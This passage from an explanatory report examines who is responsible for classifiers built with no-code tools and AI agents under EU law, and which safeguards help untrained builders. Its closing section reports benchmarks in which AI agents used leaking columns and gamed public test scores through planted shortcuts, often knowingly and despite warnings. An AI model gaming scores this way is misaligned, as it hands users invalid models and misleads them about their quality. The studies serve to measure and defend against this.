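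That company must still cooperate closely with the new provider, supply enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the company has clearly specified that its customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms of service could therefore leave the recruiter's firm with the full duties of a provider and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

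Another paragraph of the same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider will need. A supplier can't opt out of this requirement by forbidding high-risk uses, although suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt. The official explanation in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* includes services for training, retraining and testing models, which describes a no-code platform well.

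So a vendor's duties may depend on how one describes what the customer did. If a firm used the platform as a tool to develop a new system, the vendor would owe it a written agreement. If the firm changed the purpose of a system the vendor had already put on the market, the vendor could opt out. Training a classifier from the firm's own examples looks more like developing a new system, and asking a chat assistant to judge each applicant looks more like changing the purpose of an existing one. A chat assistant that writes and trains a separate classifier on request doesn't clearly fit either description. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the general point that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

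The European Commission still has to publish guidelines on these duties. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and they will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The 2026 amendments added breaches of both parts of Article 25 to the offences that can lead to fines. That gives vendors a reason to write the agreements, but also to forbid high-risk uses in their terms where they can.

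A small clinic is unlikely to negotiate with Amazon or Google. It would accept the vendor's standard contract, so its wording will matter more than anything the clinic might have asked for. The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms, free of charge.

### Research, personal use and the duty to learn

The research exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research argues that this exemption is narrow, because both the training and the use must be solely for science. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. A European hospital could therefore repeat the Montreal comparison on stored scans without taking on a provider's duties. If its doctors then started using the better model in their patients' care, the hospital could no longer rely on either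 exemption.

The Act's exemption for testing may not cover silent trials. It excludes testing in "real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A silent trial arguably counts because it uses current patients. Running one could then bring more legal work than skipping it, which would be odd given that it is the safest way to test a classifier. A hospital that skipped the trial would still have its legal duties once the model was in use.

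The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a deployer. The exemption does not mention providers, so a golfer who builds a classifier might technically still be one, but the duties that matter apply to high-risk systems and to organisations with staff. A company that gives its classifier away is still a provider, because the definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge".

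The clinic has a duty concerning "AI literacy" whether or not its classifier is high-risk. AI literacy means the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The duty has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025. At first they had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it, and under the new wording they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. They must still take account of what their staff already know, how they will use the system and on whom.

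The official reason for the change is that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. That is a fair concern for a clinic with six employees. But an organisation could easily meet the weaker duty without preventing any of the mistakes that builders make with scores and test sets. Even under the old wording, the Commission told organisations that they needed no outside training or certificate. A manager could watch a general video about chatbots, keep a record of it and still mistake a classifier's 90 per cent accuracy for a 90 per cent chance that a patient is ill.

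Another amendment may be more useful to a careful builder. To check whether a classifier works equally well for different ethnic groups, the builder needs to know which patients belong to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission, on strict conditions, to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers may use the information only when other data would not suffice, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The regulation does not require them to look for bias.

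### Medical software that a hospital makes for itself

A company that sells a diagnostic classifier in the EU has to meet the rules for medical devices, which usually requires an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* explains that a hospital making the same classifier for its own patients can avoid most of these rules, but only if no equivalent approved device meets their needs. This condition stops hospitals from using the exemption to build a cheap copy of a product already on the market, but lets them build classifiers for the rare diseases and unusual groups of patients that companies ignore.

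This exemption carries over to the AI Act. According to Hogan Lovells's summary of joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the AI Act's advisory board, in-house devices are not high-risk as products unless a notified body has assessed them. A patient could therefore have less legal protection if a doctor at the hospital built a classifier in an afternoon than if the hospital bought an identical one.

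There is a case for the exemption, because the hospital knows its patients, already answers for their care and can withdraw a bad model the same day. The exemption also suits the most promising use of no-code tools, when a domain expert needs something that no company sells. But it dates from rules written for devices in general, and making a device used to require specialist skills and equipment. If 50 employees at a hospital can each train a diagnostic classifier, the hospital needs its own way of finding out what they have made.

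This reading may not last, because the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines interpret the high-risk test broadly. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, even makers of the lowest-risk class of medical software could not argue that their AI is not high-risk on the grounds that they can certify their own products. The firm's analysis does not address in-house devices, so a hospital can't be sure whether they would be treated the same way.

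The medical device rules are changing as well. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to make them the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. A LabMed document on the reform includes wording that would cover transfers of in-house devices between health institutions. Both institutions would have to track the device, and the recipient would have to report any incident to the institution that made it.

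Sharing would help a small hospital that cannot build its own model, but it would also take classifiers to places where their builders had not tested them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, so the existing exemption still applied as of 5 December.

### Whether the builder or the vendor should carry the duty

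The AI Act places most of the responsibility on the builder, for good reasons. People who know the clinic have to make the four decisions that can't be made from a data file alone. A vendor cannot know that one receptionist records late cancellations as no-shows, or that the manager plans to use the classifier at a rural site. The builder can also decide not to publish the classifier, which is the surest way to prevent harm.

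The weakness of this view is that having a duty does not make someone able to perform it. None of the 14 non-experts Yang and colleagues interviewed doubted that their own model was valid. Legal responsibility will not make someone pause if they see no problem, especially if they have never heard of the law. A small organisation may also be unable to compensate the people it harms.

Vendors employ specialists, earn money from every customer and can prevent a mistake for all of them at once. If 10,000 customers leave a default unchanged, the vendor has in effect made that choice for all of them. A platform that splits data by image by default will produce inflated scores for many builders who have several images of each patient, and the vendor can predict this far better than they can.

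If vendors had to pay for every wrong diagnosis, they would probably ban medical uses or charge for a specialist to review each model, and the customers least able to afford the review would lose access. Vendors would also be responsible for labels they never saw. Free tools such as Weka and Orange bring in no revenue to cover such payments, which is one reason to treat their developers differently.

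It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for its own decisions. In the Rekognition dispute, Amazon should answer for giving police forces the same default threshold as people sorting pictures of chairs, and a police force should answer for running a search without finding out what the threshold meant. If a clinic's classifier fails because appointments were mislabelled, the clinic is responsible. If it fails because the platform automatically filled in missing addresses, responsibility depends on how clearly the vendor had told the manager about this. A warning on the screen should count for more than a line in the documentation that few beginners read.

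Chat assistants and agents strengthen the case against vendors. The makers of a menu-driven platform can fairly say that they did not know what a customer was building. But a manager who asks an agent for a classifier to decide which patients to double-book has stated the purpose, and the agent then chooses how to split the data, fill in missing values and set the threshold. The vendor's software therefore makes more of the decisions, and has more information when it makes them. The manager still has to supply honest labels and decide what to do with the results, but an agent that was told the purpose and kept a threshold of 0.5 without asking about costs would repeat Amazon's mistake with less excuse.

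However responsibility is divided, somebody also has to notice the error. The patient who waited an hour may blame a busy morning, and a job applicant rejected by a classifier may assume that the other candidates were better. Neither can complain about a prediction they don't know about, and usually only the clinic or firm that acted on it can tell them.

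## Which safeguards help builders without training

Few builders will hire a specialist to check a classifier they made in an afternoon, and many don't realise it needs checking. Designers have therefore tried to put some of that expertise into the software. A tool can offer advice, explain the model, prompt the builder for tests in advance or block publication, and an AI agent can now choose the method itself. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards with beginners, mostly in small experiments.

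### Guidance inside the tool

Detjen and colleagues tested mlguide, a beginners' guide to what a sound experiment needs. The user describes the problem, including the number of examples and how rare the positive category is. The guide then ranks methods for each step, using rules the team drew from research papers. The 18 participants were mostly students of technical subjects. They averaged 3.8 years of programming experience and 1.5 years of machine learning experience.

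Their task was to plan a classifier that predicts strokes. The data came from Kaggle, probably from the same stroke file whose origin Gibson and colleagues could not establish, and Detjen's team had planted traps in it:

- A new column recorded whether each stroke patient survived for three months. It was blank for everyone who had not had a stroke.
- The team deleted the body mass index of 200 stroke patients and filled in the gaps for everybody else, so a blank gave away the answer.
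- It copied 100 rows and repeated each patient's age as an age band.

Participants saw an excerpt and a summary of each column and drew up a plan without training a model. For the first half hour, they could use any help, including ChatGPT. Then they revised the plan with mlguide.

The average score for the plan rose from 5.67 to 7.78 out of a possible 22. Each of the 11 required steps earned two points, and participants lost a point for each step they left out, put in the wrong order or wrongly included. Adding one missing step in the right place was therefore worth three points, so the average gain was less than one step. Participants did not improve significantly on questions about details, such as how to split the data and which metric or statistical test to use. The more experienced participants gained most from the guide.

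Everyone used mlguide second, so part of the gain may have come from having another half hour to reconsider. But participants could already ask a chat assistant before they saw the guide, which made a gain harder to show. The same people then compared the team's no-code tool with a notebook. They enjoyed the no-code tool more, but the more experienced ones felt they performed better in the notebook, even though they had to switch off its AI features.

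An earlier experiment at Microsoft seems more encouraging. In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos gave 24 novices 45 minutes to build a classifier that finds articles about travel among 90,000 news stories and blog posts. The novices searched for articles, labelled them and listed keywords that explained their labels, and the software retrained the model as they went. Half of them received tips, such as to label an article the model had classified with low confidence. A researcher watching their screens sent the tips, following rules based on how six experienced users had worked, but the novices thought the tips came from the software.

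| Builders | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| 12 novices with tips | 0.24 |
| 12 novices without tips | 0.22 |
| 3 experts | 0.29 |

The guided novices came fairly close to the experts, but so did the unguided ones, and the difference between the two groups of novices was not significant. The experiment had only three experts, too few for a firm comparison, and no group's typical score was good. It is better evidence that novices can do this kind of work than that tips help them.

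The novices using the Microsoft tool didn't have to choose an algorithm, split or metric. They only had to recognise a travel article and say what made it one, which most people can do. The researchers measured each finished model themselves on the whole collection of articles. Detjen's participants had to make the methodological decisions, and advice did little to improve them. The two experiments are too different to settle the matter, but they suggest that a tool helps beginners more by making a methodological decision for them than by advising them on it. This works only if the tool's decision suits the data, and a random split might not suit the clinic's appointments.

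### Explanations and pictures of the model

A builder might also catch a mistake, such as a column that gives away the answer, by seeing what the model relies on.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to DashAI, a free no-code platform. The first shuffles the values in a column and measures how much worse the model becomes. The second varies the values in one column and plots how the predictions change. The third shows how much each column contributed to a single prediction, so a clinic manager could see the effect of a patient's age or earlier no-shows.

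Ten novices and ten people with machine learning experience tried the explanations. Between 80 and 100 per cent of participants completed each task, such as producing and interpreting an explanation. Novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts more often found them incomplete or lacking in detail. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082). Answers to the separate questionnaire on trust were too inconsistent with one another to be reliable.

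Abarca and colleagues write that the explanations improved people's confidence in predicting what the model would do. But every participant saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group. Completing a task also does not show that someone interpreted the explanation correctly. Higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, and the novices' good opinion would be worrying if the model had a leaking column. It would be more useful to plant such a column, as Detjen's team did, and count how many people reject the model after seeing the explanation.

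People can misread even a simple display. Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, watched 27 designers and user researchers build food classifiers with Teachable Machine. All found the tool easy to use, but many misunderstood the percentages beside each category. They took "protein 100%" to mean that the whole picture was protein, when it expressed how strongly the model favoured that category. One participant marked the model down for giving this score to a photograph of an egg, because the picture also contained other things.

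The participants got more from looking at the training images. Some noticed dark or badly framed pictures and thought about how to help users take better ones. Others asked who had decided which foods were healthy, a good question about labels that people can ask without knowing statistics.

*CUVE* (Kuppusami, Wang and Nacenta, 2026) extends this advantage to spreadsheets by turning every row into a small picture. In the clinic's file, each appointment could become a circle whose size shows the distance from home and whose colour shows the number of earlier no-shows. A neural network learns from the pictures, and the builder can put the wrongly classified ones side by side to look for a pattern.

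Eight experts and eight non-experts compared CUVE with a Python notebook. On a 100-point usability scale, the non-experts scored CUVE 16.3 points higher on average. The average difference across all 16 people was 6.4 points, which implies that the experts scored CUVE about 3.5 points lower than Python. Four of the eight experts said they preferred CUVE, but six of the eight non-experts reportedly preferred Python.

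Kuppusami and colleagues do not explain why the non-experts would prefer the tool they had rated as less usable. The sentence reporting this preference may contain a mistake, or it may be accurate, since all the participants knew some Python and several doubted that a visual tool could replace programming. Either way, the usability score alone is weak evidence that beginners would choose CUVE. All 16 participants said the pictures helped them understand the data or find patterns, but the study did not test whether those patterns were real or led to better classifiers.

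### Tests written before training

Programmers often write the tests for a piece of software before the software itself. Yang and colleagues, whose interviews showed how much non-experts rely on accuracy, proposed a similar procedure called "test-driven machine teaching". At the clinic, it would go like this:

1. Before any training, the tool shows the manager the appointments and asks for a set of test cases with the right answers. The manager might pick a regular patient who never misses a visit, a new patient at a distant site and someone who cancelled an hour beforehand.
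2. The tool warns about gaps in the selection. If every case is a no-show, it asks for some patients who attended.
3. It points out serious problems in the data and suggests columns and algorithms.
4. After training, it shows the prediction for each chosen case and suggests what to change if some are wrong.

The manager has to look at the data and decide what the classifier is for before seeing a high score that would make both steps seem unnecessary. Choosing the late cancellation might also reveal that one site records late cancellations as no-shows. A wrong prediction about a patient the manager remembers is also easier to understand than a change in F1 score.

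However, the manager picks the cases because they are interesting, so passing 27 out of 30 does not mean that the classifier is right about 90 per cent of ordinary appointments. If the manager keeps changing the model until it passes all 30, the cases become another validation set, so the tool would still need a separate, representative test set.

Yang and colleagues left the evaluation to future research, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure since. The closest study is *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), in which non-experts taught a phone to distinguish three objects of their choice. They photographed the objects for testing before they took any training pictures, partly so that the experience of training would not influence the test examples. The study shows that beginners can produce a test set first when the task is simple, but not that doing so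 gives them better models.

### Checklists, records and review

In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. The questions cover subjects including the source of the data, leakage, uncertainty and the people to whom the results apply. Detjen and colleagues cite it to support stricter standards for the whole experiment, not only the choice of model.

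A clinic manager could easily say where the data came from, but someone who has never heard of leakage would find it much harder to explain how the test set was kept free of it. Beginners who used mlguide saw which steps they needed but still struggled to choose the right method for each, which suggests that checklists have the same limit. The REFORMS checklist is probably more useful to a reviewer, who can tell a good answer from a bad one, than to an untrained builder.

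Documentation helps people who use the classifier later. In 2019 researchers at Google proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for, what data went into it and how well it works for different groups. On a card for the no-show classifier, the manager could note that it had been tested only on city sites, which would warn a successor not to use it at the rural one. But if the same patients were in both the training and test sets, the manager would record an inflated score, and the card would make it look official.

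A record of what the software did is harder to get wrong, and a platform can keep it automatically. Detjen's no-code environment stores the settings, code and scores of every run. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) shows that such records help reviewers. It examines AI systems that carry out research and write a paper about it, and uses a language model to check their work for errors. When the checker had only the paper, it detected leakage with 45.5 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 80 per cent. The checker then found 83 per cent of the cases with leakage and raised a false alarm in 22 per cent of those without.

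Even with the logs, such a checker would be useful mainly as a first filter. If one in ten of a hospital's classifiers had leakage, only about 30 per cent of the checker's warnings would be correct, so someone who understood leakage would have to follow them up.

The consultants Yang and colleagues interviewed did this kind of review by hand. They put "checkpoints" and "gates" into a project and would not start training if, for example, too many values were missing. They began with a basic model and changed one part at a time, so they knew the cause when something broke. They also explained each step to subject experts to make sure it made practical sense.

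The consultants spent much of their effort deciding what to predict, which could take up to two months. One interviewed several levels of a company's management about how they would use the results. At the clinic, a statistician might ask early on whether the manager wants to fill empty slots or choose whom to phone, a question that checking test scores would not prompt. Two months would be far too long for a classifier that sends reminders, but an hour's conversation before training and another before publishing could catch many problems. The consultants were describing their own work, though, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the clients' models with models that people built alone.

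### Blocks, warnings and limits on use

Advice and reviews work only if the builder cooperates. A platform could instead refuse to publish a classifier until it meets certain conditions, for example that no patient is in both the training and test sets. It could also require the lower end of the plausible range for the classifier's sensitivity to be at least 80 per cent. A classifier that found 9 of 10 no-shows would fail, because its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 60 per cent. One that found 90 of 100 would pass, because the larger test narrows the range to between 83 and 94 per cent.

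Builders could defeat such a rule by accident. Someone who keeps changing the settings until the button unlocks is choosing a model by its test score, so the platform would need to use a fresh test set for each attempt or limit the number of attempts. Rules like these also cannot detect a receptionist's mislabelled cancellations.

The platform could test the builder as well as the model. Wall and colleagues had novices watch about 15 minutes of training videos, then let them use the tool only if they scored at least 80 per cent on a quiz, which they could retake as often as they liked. This requirement is stricter than the EU's duty to support AI literacy, and a vendor could add it cheaply. The experiment does not show whether it helped, because every novice had to pass the quiz.

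A warning takes less of the builder's time than a block but is easier to ignore. The guided novices in the Microsoft experiment generally found their tips helpful but did not build significantly better models, and one complained that the tips kept interrupting. A specific warning, such as "312 of your 400 test images show patients who are also in the training set", gives the builder more to act on than a general reminder about leakage, but the software can produce it only if the file identifies the patients.

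Limits on high-stakes uses are harder to enforce because the platform receives only a spreadsheet, and the builder decides how to use the predictions. A vendor can ban medical diagnosis in its terms, but that won't stop a doctor who hasn't read them. Strict limits on one platform may also lead builders to use a chat assistant that writes the same classifier as ordinary code, which they can run without a publishing step that a vendor could block.

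For this reason, an organisation may do better to control the point where predictions reach its staff. A hospital could require that classifiers, whatever tool produced them, be reviewed before its records system accepts their predictions, which would also give it a list of its classifiers. None of the experiments with beginners described here let participants put a classifier to real use, so they can't show whether such controls prevent harm or mostly delay useful projects.

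### Whether AI agents can supply the missing method

Agents may make some of these safeguards unnecessary. An agent that knows how to split data and choose a metric could take over the decisions that mlguide failed to improve. Tests from 2026 show that agents often have this knowledge but do not reliably apply it when their instructions reward a high score.

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, gave agents records of hospital admissions, some real and some artificial, and had them build models that predict which patients will die in hospital. Columns such as the length of stay give strong hints but are not available when a patient arrives. In one experiment, each agent made ten attempts without being told when the prediction had to be made, and ten after an explicit instruction to predict at admission:

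| Model and month of test | Used a leaking column, no instruction | Used one despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used no leaking columns with or without the instruction, but Bao and colleagues tested it separately in a chat. The newer models did better, following the instruction every time, although the team did not keep full logs of the August runs. Without the instruction, GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake as the much older GPT-4o.

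A simple program that adds whichever column raises the score most also chose the leaking columns, so the problem is not limited to language models. When the team switched from the AUC to a measure based on precision, which suits rare outcomes better, the program still picked leaking columns in all ten runs. An agent can therefore choose a suitable metric and still end up with an invalid model.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested directly whether agents game a score. They gave seven agents artificial data with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set and failed on a hidden one. The agents' task was to raise the public score. Two language models then judged whether each final solution relied on the shortcut:

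| What the researchers planted | Share of runs that gamed the score |
|---|---|
| The same people or devices in the training and test data | 82.5% |
| Near-copies of test cases in the training data | 72.5% |
| Random labels, with nothing to learn | 16.3% |

The agents gamed the score in 57 per cent of runs. They did so more often with 100 rows of data (71 per cent) than with 100,000 (48 per cent), which puts builders with small files at greater risk. For six of the seven agents, the transcripts of at least 88 per cent of the gamed runs showed that the agent had recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut, so more knowledge of leakage would not have prevented those failures.

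The agents had been asked for a high public score, which partly excuses them. Using what is known about a person is also sensible if the same people will return, as many of the clinic's patients do. It is a shortcut only when the classifier has to work for new people. But in half the runs the instructions warned against leakage and overlap between the two sets, and the rate of gaming the score fell only from 60 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that improvement, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed the score slightly more often with the warning. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

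The instruction in *LeakBench* worked far better than this warning. Part of the reason may be that GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of the models Prasad and colleagues tested. The wording probably mattered too, because an agent told to "predict at admission" can work out which columns to leave out, whereas an agent given a general warning still has to decide what counts as leakage. Another study of 13 agents on 34 tasks, described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), fits this explanation. Stronger models gamed the score more often, but explicitly telling them not to use the public labels mostly stopped it.

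This helps builders without training, who usually know the facts that an agent needs. The clinic manager can tell the agent that it must make each prediction on the evening before the appointment, using only what the booking system contains by then, and that many patients will be new. The manager does not have to know the word "leakage", but must either think to mention these facts or use an agent that asks about them.

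*LeakBench* also includes an automatic check that does not depend on the agent following instructions. Someone records when each column becomes available, and the program rejects any model that uses a column that isn't available until after the prediction is made. A column computed from others counts as available only when all of them are, and a computed column of unknown origin fails the check. In the August experiment, neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-chat used a leaking column in its final model once it received this feedback. Looking for suspicious column names did not work, because a leaking column can have any name. The check depends on the recorded times being correct, and clinical experts have not yet reviewed the ones in *LeakBench*. At the clinic, the receptionists would be the right people to ask about when each column is filled in.

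*A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) proposes having a second agent review each of the first agent's decisions, including for possible leakage, as well as the final score. Agents may pick up some errors from the examples they imitate. *SemPipes* (2026) reports a brief check in which two agent systems, AIDE and CatDB, tended to reproduce leakage from code on Kaggle. A reviewer that had learned from the same code might miss the same errors, so it would help to add an independent program that checks for patients who appear in both the training and test data, and for columns filled in too late to use for prediction.

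*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes an agent that turns a clinician's request in ordinary language into a structured description of the task, which the clinician can correct before approving it. The agent then writes the code and keeps only the changes that improve the model. Six clinicians tried the system without programming and answered ten questions about the experience. Their answers can show whether they liked working this way, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake in the description.

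The usual tests of agents do not fill this gap. MLE-bench, a well-known one, scores agents on 75 Kaggle competitions. The organisers have already chosen the question, the data and the metric, so a high score does not show that an agent would ask the clinic manager about the rural site. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) notes that MLE-bench does not measure how much expertise a person needs to get a good result from an agent. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), which is about predicting faults in machines, says that such competitions do not test whether a model keeps working on machines that were not in its training data.
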